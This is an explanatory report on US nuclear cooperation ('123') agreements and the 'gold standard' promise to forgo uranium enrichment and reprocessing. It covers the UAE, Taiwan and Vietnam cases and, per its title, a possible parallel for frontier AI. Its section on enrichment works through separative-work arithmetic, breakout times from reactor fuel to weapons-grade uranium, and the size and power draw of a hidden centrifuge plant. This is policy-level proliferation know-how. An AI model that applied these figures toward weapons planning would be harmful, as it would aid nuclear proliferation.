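# The "gold standard" in US nuclear cooperation agreements: giving up uranium enrichment in exchange for nuclear trade, and whether a similar bargain could work for frontier AI

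## What a US nuclear cooperation agreement is, and why enrichment is the sticking point

A nuclear cooperation agreement is a framework between two governments that allows American companies to sell reactors, major reactor parts and reactor fuel to the other country. Officials call it a 123 agreement, after the section of the US Atomic Energy Act that requires one before any major civilian nuclear export. It authorises trade but does not oblige anyone to trade. Since 2009 the United States has sometimes also asked the buyer for a binding promise not to make nuclear fuel at home, either by enriching uranium or by separating plutonium from spent reactor fuel. The Act does not require this promise. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) gave it in 2009, and people in Washington began calling it the "gold standard". Other governments have refused it. Their reasons, and Washington's wavering over how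 hard to insist, also bear on whether states might agree not to build their own frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models of the day) if they could count on access to someone else's.

### From ore to spent fuel

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. Uranium-235, the isotope that splits readily and releases energy, makes up 0.7 percent, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 percent uranium-235. Raising the share of uranium-235 is called enrichment.

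*Nuclear Fuel Cycle Overview*, published by the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, describes how much material it takes to run a typical 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power for a year. Miners dig 20,000 to 400,000 tonnes of ore. A mill crushes and leaches the ore to produce 249 tonnes of uranium oxide, or "yellowcake", which contains 211 tonnes of uranium. A conversion plant turns the oxide into uranium hexafluoride, which becomes a gas at a fairly low temperature. An enrichment plant separates the gas into a stream containing 24.3 tonnes of uranium at 4.5 percent uranium-235 and a much larger stream of depleted uranium, called "tails". A fabrication plant then bakes the enriched uranium into ceramic pellets and seals them in metal tubes, which spend about three years in the reactor.

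Spent fuel is still mostly uranium, but each year's spent fuel also holds about 280 kilograms of heavier elements, mainly plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might take, so a year's spent fuel contains enough for some thirty bombs. But the plutonium is inside intensely radioactive rods, and no one can use it until the fuel is reprocessed, which involves cutting up the rods and dissolving them in acid.

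A country that buys its reactor fuel abroad can run reactors for decades without enriching uranium or reprocessing spent fuel. That is why the United States asks its partners to give up both under the gold standard.

### Why fuel and bombs share a machine

Commercial plants now enrich uranium with centrifuges. Operators feed uranium hexafluoride gas into a rotor spinning at 50,000 to 70,000 revolutions per minute and draw off the slightly lighter gas, richer in uranium-235, that gathers near the centre. One machine processes little gas and enriches it only slightly, so engineers connect machines in series to raise the enrichment and in parallel to raise the flow, an arrangement called a cascade. The same machines can enrich uranium to 4 percent or 90 percent. An operator can feed low-enriched uranium back through the same cascade and begin to get highly enriched uranium within days, or re-pipe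 the machines into a longer, narrower cascade, which takes weeks or months more but wastes less.

The industry measures the effort in separative work units (SWU). The measure rests on a value function, which the physicist Paul Dirac derived, for a kilogram of uranium in which a fraction x is uranium-235:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The work is the value of what comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in. With P kilograms of product, T of tails and F of feed, and with p, t and f for their uranium-235 fractions:

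SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

The uranium-235 has to balance as well, which fixes the feed: F = P × (p − t) / (f − t).

Making one kilogram of 90 percent enriched uranium from natural uranium (0.711 percent uranium-235), with tails of 0.3 percent, takes 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218.2 kilograms of feed, of which 217.2 end up as tails. The values of product, tails and feed are 1.758, 5.771 and 4.869 per kilogram, so the enrichment work is 1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6, or about 193 separative work units (SWU). The IAEA's significant quantity for highly enriched uranium is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the amount in 27.8 kilograms of 90 percent material. Producing that much takes about 5,400 SWU and six tonnes of natural uranium.

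A reactor needs far more separative work each year than a bomb does. The World Nuclear Association's *Uranium Enrichment* puts the requirement for a typical 1,000-megawatt unit at about 140,000 SWU a year. (The association's fuel cycle overview gives 182,000, for a year at full power and with less uranium-235 left in the tails.) So a plant just big enough to fuel one reactor does as much separative work as a bomb requires every two weeks, or enough for about 26 bombs a year.

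The work also comes early. Here is the same formula applied in steps to the 27.8 kilograms, with tails of 0.3 percent throughout:

| Uranium-235 share | Uranium remaining (kg) | Work done so far (SWU) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 6,070 | 0 | 0% |
| 5% (reactor fuel) | 530 | 3,820 | 71% |
| 20% | 127 | 4,850 | 90% |
| 90% (weapons-grade) | 27.8 | 5,360 | 100% |

The reason is that enrichment is mostly the removal of uranium-238. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of it for each atom of uranium-235. At 5 percent enrichment there are 19, and at 20 percent only four. According to the World Nuclear Association, a tonne of natural uranium might end up as 120 to 130 kilograms of power-reactor fuel, 26 kilograms of typical research-reactor fuel or 5.6 kilograms of weapons-grade material, and the last stage of enrichment adds little effort. The Arms Control Association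 (2026), a Washington group that opposes helping Saudi Arabia to enrich, describes the work up to 20 percent as the "significant majority" of what 90 percent requires.

A state that already holds reactor fuel would need less time. The 530 kilograms in the table are about 3 percent of what one of the newer reactor designs uses in a year, and a 140,000-SWU plant could do the remaining 1,540 SWU in about four days. A real operator would be slower, because this idealised figure leaves out re-piping, start-up and losses. Even so, inspectors would have to notice, and governments agree on a response, within weeks at best.

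The other worry is that a country could enrich uranium in a secret plant. By the World Nuclear Association's figures, modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per SWU, against 2,500 for the gaseous diffusion plants they replaced. A hidden centrifuge plant making enough enriched uranium for one bomb a year would therefore draw a steady 31 kilowatts, about the load of two dozen American homes. European centrifuges do 40 to 100 SWU a year each, so between 54 and 135 of them would be enough. A newcomer would have worse machines. With the old design that Pakistan copied from the European firm Urenco, it would need closer to 1,800, which would still fit in an ordinary industrial building.

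A state can have honest reasons for wanting its own enrichment plant. Enrichment accounts for only about 5 percent of the cost of nuclear electricity, so a national plant that charged three times the market price would raise the cost of that electricity by about a tenth. A government that fears being cut off from foreign fuel may consider that a small price for a secure supply.

### Is there a right to enrich?

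The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, requires member states without nuclear weapons not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. Article IV preserves their "inalienable right" to develop "research, production and use of nuclear energy for peaceful purposes without discrimination". They must exercise that right in conformity with Articles I and II, which forbid spreading and acquiring nuclear weapons.

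Diplomats have argued for decades over whether the right to peaceful nuclear energy in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty covers enrichment. Those who think it does can point out that making fuel is part of producing nuclear energy in any ordinary sense, and that the drafters excluded no particular technology. Practice also supports this reading, since non-nuclear-weapon states such as Japan, Brazil, Germany and the Netherlands host enrichment plants under inspection. Even the Arms Control Association accepts that Saudi Arabia may legally enrich under the treaty's safeguards.

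Under the narrower reading, which American negotiators pressed on Iran, a right to nuclear energy need not include a right to every way of fuelling it, because Article IV never mentions enrichment. Its advocates add that the right is conditional, so a state that has hidden nuclear work from inspectors, as Iran had, cannot claim the full benefit. In 2006 the UN Security Council demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment, which is hard to reconcile with an absolute right to enrich.

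Part of the dispute over whether states have a right to enrich comes from using "right" in two senses. If it means only that enrichment under safeguards does not breach the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the broad reading of Article IV seems hard to dispute. If it means a claim on other states for help, the case is much weaker. Article IV's second paragraph does commit the parties to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and know-how, but suppliers have never taken that as a duty to sell centrifuges.

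Either way, a state can agree not to use a right it has. The UAE did so: Article 12 of its agreement leaves the "inalienable right" untouched, and Article 4 refers to the country's "voluntary decision to forego" enrichment and reprocessing. This resolves the legal problem, but the political one is harder, because a government that gives up what Japan does openly will have in mind that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes the right "without discrimination".

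### What section 123 requires

Section 123, which sits in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare* title, has nine conditions. Put briefly, a partner without nuclear weapons must:

1. keep safeguards on everything it receives, and on any plutonium or enriched uranium it makes with it, for as long as it has the material, even if the agreement ends;
2. accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities;
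3. use nothing it receives for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose;
4. return the goods on demand if it detonates a nuclear device or abandons its IAEA safeguards agreement;
5. pass nothing on to others without US consent;
6. protect the material physically;
7. neither enrich nor reprocess US-linked material without prior US approval;
8. store plutonium, uranium-233 and uranium enriched above 20 percent only where the United States has approved;
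9. apply all of the above to anything it builds with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States.

The Atomic Energy Act does not require a partner country to forgo enrichment, although some experts want it to, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* by Kerr and Nikitin (2026) of the Congressional Research Service. So when an administration seeks the gold standard, the partner's negotiators know it is asking for more than the law requires.

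Congress then reviews the agreement. The president sends the text to the foreign affairs committees of both chambers, with an unclassified Nuclear Proliferation Assessment Statement that explains how the agreement meets the nine conditions. The committees get at least 30 days of consultation, and Congress as a whole then gets 60 more. These are days of "continuous session", which include weekends but exclude days when either chamber has adjourned for more than three days under a concurrent resolution. If Congress adjourns for good at the end of its term, the count restarts. For example, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United Arab Emirates Nuclear Program and Proposed U.S. Nuclear Cooperation*, the Obama administration submitted the UAE agreement on May 21, 2009, and the 90 days ended on October 17, almost five months later.

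The agreement can then take effect without a vote of approval, unless Congress has blocked it. To block it, both chambers must pass a joint resolution of disapproval. The president who negotiated the deal can veto that resolution, and overriding the veto takes two thirds of each chamber. Until 1985, Congress could block an agreement with a concurrent resolution, which needs no presidential signature. Congress changed the rule two years after the Supreme Court struck down legislative vetoes of that kind in *INS v. Chadha*.

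An agreement that the president exempts from any of the nine conditions takes effect only if Congress passes a law approving it. India, which has nuclear weapons and is not a party to the NPT, could not meet the second condition, so its agreement needed acts of Congress in 2006 and 2008. Congress can also add its own conditions through ordinary legislation. It approved cooperation with China in 1985 but barred export licences until the president certified China's good conduct, which no president did until January 1998.

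### Consent over material, renunciation over territory

The seventh condition creates what negotiators call consent rights, which attach to nuclear material. Article 6 of the UAE agreement, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009), covers uranium that came from the United States and also material that a partner has used in, or produced with, American equipment. If a country buys an American reactor and runs it on Kazakh uranium enriched at a French plant, the United States can still veto reprocessing of the spent fuel, because the fuel went through an American reactor. If the reactor comes from elsewhere and only a third of the uranium is American, the agreement's annex gives the United States rights over a third of the plutonium.

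If the same country mines its own uranium and enriches it in centrifuges it designed itself, nothing in the process is American, so it doesn't need US consent. The US could withhold export licences in protest, but the country would not have broken any promise under the seventh condition.

The gold standard, as written in Article 7 of the UAE agreement, rules out enrichment and reprocessing anywhere on the country's territory, wherever the uranium or the machines come from. If the UAE breaks this commitment, the United States can end cooperation and demand its goods back. Giving up enrichment and reprocessing is a far bigger concession than accepting US consent rights, and people often confuse the two when they talk about the United States "allowing" a partner to enrich.

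A partner ordinarily asks for consent each time, but consent can also be given in advance. When a partner asks to reprocess, the Department of Energy must publish a finding that the arrangement would not harm US security, send Congress its reasons, and wait 15 days of continuous session. For newer plants (the cut-off is March 1978), officials must give foremost weight to "timely warning", meaning whether the United States would learn of a diversion well before the state could turn the material into a bomb. Japan went through such approvals from 1978, when it asked to ship spent fuel to Britain for reprocessing. In the agreement that took effect in 1988, it obtained advance consent for a thirty-year programme of such shipments. South Korean governments have resented this advantage. India also has consent, on condition that it reprocess in new national facilities under IAEA safeguards.

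### Safeguards and the suppliers' rule

All of this assumes that compliance can be checked. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which the NPT requires of states without nuclear weapons, a government declares its nuclear material and IAEA inspectors verify the declaration. The difficulty is finding what the government leaves out. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme despite having such an agreement. After the discoveries there and in North Korea in the early 1990s, the IAEA's members drew up a model Additional Protocol in 1997.

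The protocol extends inspectors' access to places that support a nuclear programme but hold no nuclear material, such as centrifuge workshops, research laboratories and uranium mines. Inspectors may visit at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enriched uranium. They may also ask for access to undeclared sites to settle a question. Access to the workshops is important because a small centrifuge plant uses so little power that inspectors may have a better chance of finding the people making the rotors than the plant itself.

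States join the Additional Protocol voluntarily. Kerr and Nikitin count 146 protocols in force as of September 2026, and Argentina and Brazil are the only countries with active 123 agreements that have none. US law does not require partner countries to have a protocol. But since the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020, a president who wants a new agreement with a country that is not implementing a protocol must first send Congress a report justifying the agreement and then wait 90 days.

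The Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 states that sell nuclear technology and coordinate their export policies, agreed in 2011 that members should authorise exports of enrichment or reprocessing technology only to a recipient with a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The guidelines make an exception for a recipient that, "pending this", is implementing "appropriate safeguards agreements in cooperation with the IAEA", including a regional accounting system like the one Argentina and Brazil run together. The guidelines are not binding, and they cover only exports, not centrifuges that a state develops itself. It is unsettled whether the exception also covers the bilateral safeguards agreement that the United States negotiated with Saudi Arabia in place of the protocol. The Arms Control Association regards that agreement as a departure from the guidelines.

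The protocol is also why "gold standard" has two meanings. P. J. Crowley, a State Department spokesperson, applied the phrase to the UAE agreement in August 2010. Narrowly, it means a legally binding promise to forgo enrichment and reprocessing, but members of Congress often use it to mean that promise plus an Additional Protocol. The ambiguity did no harm at first because the UAE accepted both, but it causes confusion when the phrase is applied to other countries. South Korea has a protocol in force but has not renounced enrichment, and the 2026 Saudi agreement requires neither.

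If a state has renounced enrichment, any centrifuge plant on its soil is a breach, and no one has to prove what the plant was for. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors a chance of finding such a plant.

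## The United Arab Emirates: a binding promise not to enrich

The United Arab Emirates decided against making its own nuclear fuel before Washington asked it for a binding promise. In the spring of 2008, when it had no reactors and no nuclear material to inspect, its government published a policy paper on nuclear energy. (The preamble to the 2009 agreement dates the paper to March, the Congressional Research Service to April.) Most of the paper's seven commitments were general, covering matters such as transparency and safety, but in the sixth the UAE renounced domestic enrichment and reprocessing "in favour of long-term commitments for the secure external supply of nuclear fuel". The government also wrote that it hoped to offer a model for other countries without nuclear industries.

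On April 21, 2008, the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding in Manama, Bahrain, where the UAE affirmed its policy. The memorandum was a statement of intent with no legal force, and the United States signed similar ones with Bahrain, Jordan and Saudi Arabia the next month. On January 15, 2009, five days before George W. Bush left office, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice and the UAE's foreign minister, Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, signed a 123 agreement.

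That text never took effect. After Barack Obama became president, the two governments reopened it "principally to add a provision explicitly prohibiting" the UAE from having enrichment, reprocessing and similar plants, or doing such work, on its territory. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Energy Secretary Steven Chu gave this reason in an April 2009 memorandum to Obama, which the U.S. House of Representatives printed with the agreement. The provision became Article 7 of the new version, which James Steinberg, the deputy secretary of state, and Yousef Al Otaiba, the UAE's ambassador, signed on May 21, 2009.

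With Article 7 in force, the UAE needs US agreement to reverse its renunciation of enrichment. In January the renunciation was still UAE policy, which the government could have dropped on its own. US consent rights alone would not have stopped the UAE from enriching without American material or equipment.

Congress let the review period pass without blocking the agreement. The UAE cabinet approved it on October 26, 2009, and it entered into force on December 17, when the two governments exchanged diplomatic notes. By then the UAE had already banned enrichment and reprocessing under its own law. The Federal Supreme Council, made up of the rulers of the seven emirates, had adopted the ban in early October as part of Federal Law 6 of 2009. The law also set up a nuclear regulator, whose first head, William Travers, had been a senior official of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The UAE can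 repeal the law without anyone else's consent, so on its own it would be a weaker commitment than Article 7.

### The agreement, article by article

Article 7 covers more than enrichment and reprocessing. The UAE may not have any "sensitive nuclear facilities" on its territory, which Article 1 defines to include plants that make heavy water or fuel containing plutonium. Heavy water reactors can run on natural uranium, so a country could use them to produce plutonium without enriching anything. The UAE also may not engage in activities "for, or relating to" enrichment or reprocessing, which on a natural reading includes laboratory research and centrifuge manufacturing. Nor may it cut up or dissolve spent fuel, although it may examine used fuel rods if the United States agrees.

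The ban applies only within the UAE, however, so the country could buy a share in an enrichment plant in Europe without breaching Article 7. The article also does not cover uranium mining, and the agreement lists uranium exploration as a field of cooperation. In its own policy paper, the UAE government went further and promised to stay out of the whole fuel cycle except waste management.

The agreement also bars the United States from transferring enrichment or reprocessing technology. Apart from small samples, any uranium the United States sends must be enriched to less than 20 percent. Before the United States could license any exports, the UAE had to bring an Additional Protocol into force, which no earlier US agreement had required. The UAE also had to give up its "small quantities protocol", which suspends most safeguards procedures in countries with very little nuclear material. It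 brought its Additional Protocol into force on December 20, 2010, a year after the agreement.

If the IAEA ever stopped inspecting, the Agreed Minute, an annex that forms part of the agreement, would entitle American officials to review facility designs, demand records and send their own inspectors.

If the UAE breaks the promise, Article 13 allows the United States to stop cooperating, demand the return of what it supplied and of any plutonium produced with it, and terminate the agreement on 90 days' notice. The United States must pay fair market value for whatever it takes back. It must also consider whether the breach was deliberate. If it was not, and the UAE can correct it, the United States must try to allow a reasonable time to do so.

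The penalties in Article 13 are commercial and would not close a centrifuge plant, so their deterrent effect depends on how much the UAE would lose. It had very little to lose in 2009, when it had no reactors, but it has much more now that nuclear plants supply about a quarter of its electricity.

Under Article 12, both countries keep their rights under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the UAE owes its Article 7 promise not to enrich only to the United States. If it built a declared enrichment plant and opened it to IAEA inspectors, it would breach its agreement with Washington but not the treaty. The wording also spared the UAE from taking the American side in the dispute over whether the treaty protects a right to enrich.

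Article 4 contains most of what the United States owes in return. It says the United States "shall endeavor" to take "necessary and feasible" steps to assure a reliable supply of fuel, including timely exports, so a government that tried and failed would not be in breach. The two sides must also consider the UAE's decision not to enrich when they settle how much fuel it may hold, which seems to favour a larger reserve than it would otherwise need.

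The UAE got a firmer commitment on spent fuel. At its request, the United States consented in advance to shipments to France and Britain for storage or reprocessing. Any plutonium separated there stays in Europe unless the United States and the UAE agree to send it back. American officials accepted the UAE's argument that a country without reprocessing has fewer ways to deal with its waste. They also saw an advantage in moving spent fuel out of the Middle East.

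### How permanent the promise is

The UAE's agreement only roughly fits the Arms Control Association's description of the gold standard as a requirement to permanently give up enrichment and reprocessing.

The agreement runs for 30 years, until December 2039, unless the two governments extend it. Before then, either government can terminate it only if the other has committed a serious breach. Under Article 17, the Article 7 ban continues after expiry for as long as any material, equipment or components covered by the agreement remain in the UAE or under its control, unless the two governments agree that these are no longer usable for nuclear purposes.

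The covered items include plutonium in spent fuel, if the fuel was American or went through American equipment. The UAE's four reactors are designed to run for 60 years, and the last began commercial operation in 2024. So the ban could easily last into the 2080s, and longer if the spent fuel stays in the country.

The ban could still end. After 2039 the UAE could in principle end it by sending every covered item abroad, but that would be very expensive, at least while the reactors were still running. The two governments can also amend the agreement whenever they both want to, and Article 14 lists regional developments and the UAE's energy needs among the grounds for a review. The promise has no fixed end date, and the UAE cannot end it alone at any reasonable cost.

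### Why the UAE agreed

The UAE gave up nothing it already had. American officials wrote in 2009 that it had "virtually no indigenous science and technology base in the nuclear area". Its experience amounted to a few IAEA assistance projects, including one on uranium exploration in 1984 and a feasibility study, approved in 2005, for a nuclear power and desalination plant. It planned to hire foreigners to build and run its first reactors while Emiratis learned the work.

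An enrichment programme would have taken the UAE many years, and it would have made little commercial sense for four reactors because enrichment adds little to the cost of nuclear electricity. It would also have alarmed other countries, because a plant able to fuel those reactors could instead enrich uranium for bombs. By the World Nuclear Association's rule of thumb, fuelling four 1,400-megawatt reactors takes about 784,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, which is enough for about 145 bombs.

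The UAE also had a reputation to repair. Traders in Dubai, a major regional port, re-exported goods to Iran, some of them useful for weapons. The smuggling network of A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, had used Dubai as a hub. Some members of Congress therefore doubted that the UAE was a safe place to send nuclear technology. One bill would have required Obama to certify that the UAE had tightened its export controls and curbed illicit trade with Iran before the agreement could take effect or the United States could approve related exports. The UAE had passed a stronger export control law in 2007, but in mid-2010, according to the Congressional Research Service, it had still not issued the implementing regulations or fully staffed the enforcement body. Individual emirates handled enforcement in the meantime.

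Renouncing enrichment did nothing to stop smuggling, but it meant that members of Congress who worried about leaks to Iran did not also have to worry about an Emirati fuel programme, and several welcomed the commitment. The agreement might well have survived congressional review without Article 7, since the president could have vetoed an attempt to block it. But Congress could have attached conditions to exports, as it had with China, and the UAE had reason to want members' goodwill because it relied heavily on the United States for its defence. In 2007 and 2008 alone, the Bush administration notified Congress of possible arms sales to the UAE worth more than $19.4 billion.

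UAE officials also estimated that the country would have to expand its generating capacity from 16 gigawatts to 40 by 2020, with electricity demand growing by 9 percent a year. They argued that there was not enough natural gas available for this, and the UAE was already importing about 2 billion cubic feet a day from Qatar. Burning oil would have meant giving up export income, and coal would have been dirty and also imported. They estimated that solar and wind could supply at most 6 to 7 percent of peak demand by 2020. The officials did not publish the cost and energy figures behind these estimates, so outsiders could not check them. They underestimated solar power, apparently a common mistake at the time. They wanted reactors soon, and a dispute over enrichment would have delayed them by years.

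The wish to be a model seems to have been sincere, and it suited both governments. Obama wrote to Congress that the agreement could serve as a model for other countries in the region. A small, ambitious state gains some standing by setting an international standard, at least while others follow it.

Because the UAE announced its policy of not enriching before any agreement existed, it is difficult to say how much the prospect of US cooperation influenced that decision. The UAE may have offered in 2008 what it expected Washington to ask for, or it may have concluded that enrichment was not worth having. In 2009 the United States did get the UAE to make the promise binding. The published documents record no separate concession in return, and the UAE accepted Article 7 within four months of signing a text that lacked that article.

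### What the UAE got: the Barakah plant

In late 2009 the UAE picked the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO), a South Korean utility, to build four APR1400 reactors at Barakah, on the coast of Abu Dhabi near the Saudi border. South Korea's export bank agreed to lend $10 billion. Although the UAE did not buy American reactors, its agreement with the United States still mattered. The APR1400 is derived from an American design and some of its important parts come from American suppliers, so the project needed US export approvals.

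American firms earned money from the programme before there was an agreement. CH2M Hill of Colorado won a ten-year contract in October 2008 to manage the evaluation and design stage, and Thorium Power of Virginia sold advice on setting up the regulator and the state nuclear company. The US Energy Department could authorise this kind of assistance without a 123 agreement.

The UAE had planned to start the first reactor at Barakah in 2017 and have all four running by 2020. The first began commercial operation in 2021 and the fourth in 2024, a delay that is not unusual for recent reactor projects in Europe and the United States. The plant now supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity, according to *Trump in Trouble* (Hacohen and Nachtigal, 2026), a Hebrew article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat.

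The UAE has also kept its side of the bargain, as far as anyone can tell. It still does not enrich uranium, as Al-Monitor's *US announces civilian nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) noted. In its report on 2025, the IAEA gave the UAE its "broader conclusion" for the fourth year running, according to Rasheed's Gulf News article *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* This conclusion, the agency's highest level of assurance, means that all declared nuclear material remains in peaceful use and that inspectors have found no sign of undeclared material or activities. The agency can draw the second part only where an Additional Protocol gives it wider access.

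Depending on a few large reactors in a dangerous region has its own risks. Gulf News reported an IAEA warning that an attack on the Barakah plant threatened nuclear safety.

### The equal-terms clause

The UAE obtained some protection in case its neighbours later got a better deal. In the Agreed Minute, under the heading "Equal Terms and Condition for Cooperation", the United States confirms that the terms it gives the UAE shall be "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those in its nuclear cooperation agreements with other Middle Eastern states that have no nuclear weapons.

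If that stops being true, the United States must, on request, give the UAE full details of the improved terms, to the extent that US law and its agreements with the other state allow. It must also, if asked, consult the UAE about "the possibility of amending" the agreement to restore equality.

This is much less than a right to the same terms, because nothing adjusts automatically. Article 7 stays in force however long the consultations last, and Article 14 requires both governments to agree to any amendment. An amended text would also go back through the section 123 process, with a new proliferation assessment and congressional review.

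The United States could probably hold the consultations and then decline to amend the agreement. Governments that write a specific remedy into an agreement usually mean it to be the remedy, and here they chose consultation about a possible amendment. The UAE could fairly object that the clause begins with a flat commitment that the UAE's terms "shall be" no less favourable, and that talks without a result would leave this commitment unmet. But no court could settle the question. Article 15 provides only for negotiation, consultation and other peaceful means, such as an expert inquiry if both sides want one, so the UAE's real leverage would be political.

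The clause also compares the UAE only with states in the Middle East, a region the agreement does not define, so US concessions to South Korea are irrelevant. It covers only peaceful nuclear cooperation agreements with the United States. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which accepted limited enrichment there, was not such an agreement.

American negotiators modelled the clause on a similar provision in the 1981 agreement between the United States and Egypt. They also took from it another unusual provision, which gives the United States the right to require the removal of enriched uranium and plutonium from the partner country in exceptional circumstances.

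Since the UAE was the first partner to renounce enrichment in such an agreement, Egypt's terms must already have been more permissive on this point in 2009. Read literally, then, the equal-terms clause was untrue when it was signed. Neither government seems to have read it literally, and its reference to terms given "from time to time" suggests that both had future agreements in mind.

On July 22, 2026, President Trump announced a nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia that leaves a path to enrichment and does not require an Additional Protocol. If the UAE complained that these terms are better than its own, the United States could reply that the Saudis do not yet have permission to enrich, only a two-year joint study after which the two governments may agree to it. That reply has some force on enrichment but does not address the Additional Protocol, which the UAE had to accept before it could receive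 any American exports. The UAE would probably also have to wait until the Saudi agreement was in force, because until then it is hard to say that the United States has given Saudi Arabia anything.

Several commentators have described the clause as stronger than it is. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote that the UAE agreement "permits revision" if a neighbour gets more permissive terms, and the Arms Control Association wrote that the UAE "could renegotiate". Both statements are true in a sense, but the two governments could always have revised the agreement by mutual consent. The clause adds an American duty to disclose the neighbour's terms and to talk. It may also reflect a wider policy. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Mirage* treats equal terms in the Middle East as US regional policy, which an American-built enrichment plant in Saudi Arabia would undermine.

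The right to details could be the more useful part. Two confidential side letters accompany the Saudi agreement, and the Arms Control Association thinks they probably contain more detail on the terms for enrichment. The UAE is entitled to ask what the letters say, but the United States could still withhold anything it has agreed with Riyadh to keep secret.

As of early December 2026, there is no public sign that the UAE has used either right. Hacohen and Nachtigal reported on July 26, citing The New York Times, that it was demanding to reopen its agreement. But they quoted no Emirati official, and they ended by asking whether Abu Dhabi would use the clause, which is hard to reconcile with a demand already made. This report alone is not enough to establish that the UAE invoked either right.

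Official statements since then have stressed compliance. In November Hamad Al Kaabi, the director-general of the UAE's nuclear regulator, responded to the IAEA's conclusion by reaffirming the country's "unwavering commitment" to the highest standards of non-proliferation, according to Rasheed. His published remarks do not mention enrichment, Saudi Arabia or the clause, though a regulator would be unlikely to be the one to announce a change of policy.

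The UAE has reasons to press the matter. Its relations with Saudi Arabia are uneasy, and the Atlantic Council's *Experts react* includes the view that Riyadh gains standing from a deal that appears better than the UAE's. Hacohen and Nachtigal add that the UAE needs large amounts of reliable power for its data centres, but it can meet that need with more reactors, without enriching uranium itself.

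The UAE also has reasons to keep quiet. Al Otaiba, who signed the agreement in 2009, is still the ambassador in Washington. On July 10, 2026, twelve days before Trump's announcement, he welcomed an improvement in the UAE's status under US export controls, which govern the AI chips it wants to buy (Al Otaiba 2026, *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba*). While it is seeking those chips, the UAE might prefer to raise the Saudi terms in private, and it might ask for something other than centrifuges.

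## Taiwan, Vietnam and Jordan: the standard applied unevenly

In 2008 the United States signed non-binding memoranda on nuclear cooperation with Bahrain, Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the UAE. According to the Congressional Research Service, the State Department thought them useful because they gave American officials an early chance to ask for commitments on safeguards and technology. Arms Control Today's *U.S., UAE Sign New Nuclear Cooperation Pact* reports that Bahrain and Saudi Arabia agreed not to pursue sensitive nuclear technologies, but it mentions no such promise from Jordan.

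Of the four governments, only the UAE later made its promise binding. Bahrain and Jordan are still not on the list of 123 agreements that Kerr and Nikitin updated in September 2026, and Saudi Arabia signed one that July on quite different terms. A state without reactors or centrifuges gives up nothing by writing that it plans to buy fuel abroad, so the memoranda were a poor guide to what these governments would later sign.

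The Obama administration got a binding promise from Taiwan, settled for a non-binding one from Vietnam, and reached no agreement with Jordan.

### Taiwan

The United States does not formally recognise Taiwan's government, so two unofficial bodies, the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office, signed the agreement on December 20, 2013. It took effect in June 2014 and replaced one from 1972. In the text that the White House sent to Congress, Article 7 follows the UAE model closely. Taiwan's authorities "shall not possess sensitive nuclear facilities" or engage in activities related to enrichment or reprocessing. The ban also covers anyone acting with the authorities' knowledge, which would include a private company. Taiwan's renunciation is as binding as the UAE's, which Kerr and Nikitin describe as unique among US agreements.

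Taiwan could hardly have refused the US terms. American companies had supplied all its power reactors, and the United States supplied all its fuel, as Thomas Countryman, the assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation, told senators at a January 2014 hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Section 123* (2015). Taiwan could not easily have turned to France or Russia either. IAEA inspectors work in Taiwan under a 1971 three-way agreement with the United States, which lasts only as long as Washington and Taipei have a nuclear cooperation agreement. Without one, the IAEA could keep inspecting what was already on the island but nothing new, and all trade that required safeguards would stop, whoever the supplier was.

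The agreement also treats all reactors and nuclear material in Taiwan as if they came from the United States. Taiwan may not produce or import more of either without the written consent of both sides. So even if the agreement had omitted Article 7, Taiwan would have needed American permission to enrich uranium lawfully. The renunciation added little to US consent rights in Taiwan, though a renunciation usually adds a great deal.

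Taiwan's stated reason for accepting the standard was that it did not want to enrich uranium. In the agreement's preamble it declares its intent to rely on international fuel markets "as an alternative to the pursuit of enrichment and reprocessing", and American officials described Article 7 as giving legal weight to a longstanding policy. But Taiwan had run a secret nuclear weapons programme until the United States made it stop in 1988, and in his message to Congress Obama vouched for its record only "over the last two decades".

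Unlike the UAE agreement, Taiwan's has no expiry date. Either side can end it on a year's notice, but the ban in Article 7 would still apply as long as any covered material or equipment remains on the island. Because the agreement covers everything nuclear there, the ban will last at least as long as Taiwan's spent fuel stays on the island. Senator Bob Corker, the senior Republican on the committee, welcomed the renunciation but disliked the indefinite term because Congress would never get to review a renewal. Countryman answered that the safeguards depended on the agreement staying in force.

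### Vietnam

Vietnam and the United States signed a memorandum on nuclear cooperation in March 2010. That August the Wall Street Journal reported that the two governments were discussing an agreement that would not commit Vietnam to forgoing uranium enrichment. The State Department responded that it would welcome such a commitment but that the decision was Vietnam's. A month later a senior Energy Department official called it "inappropriate" at that stage to ask Vietnam to give up its options, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Vietnam Nuclear Cooperation Agreement*.

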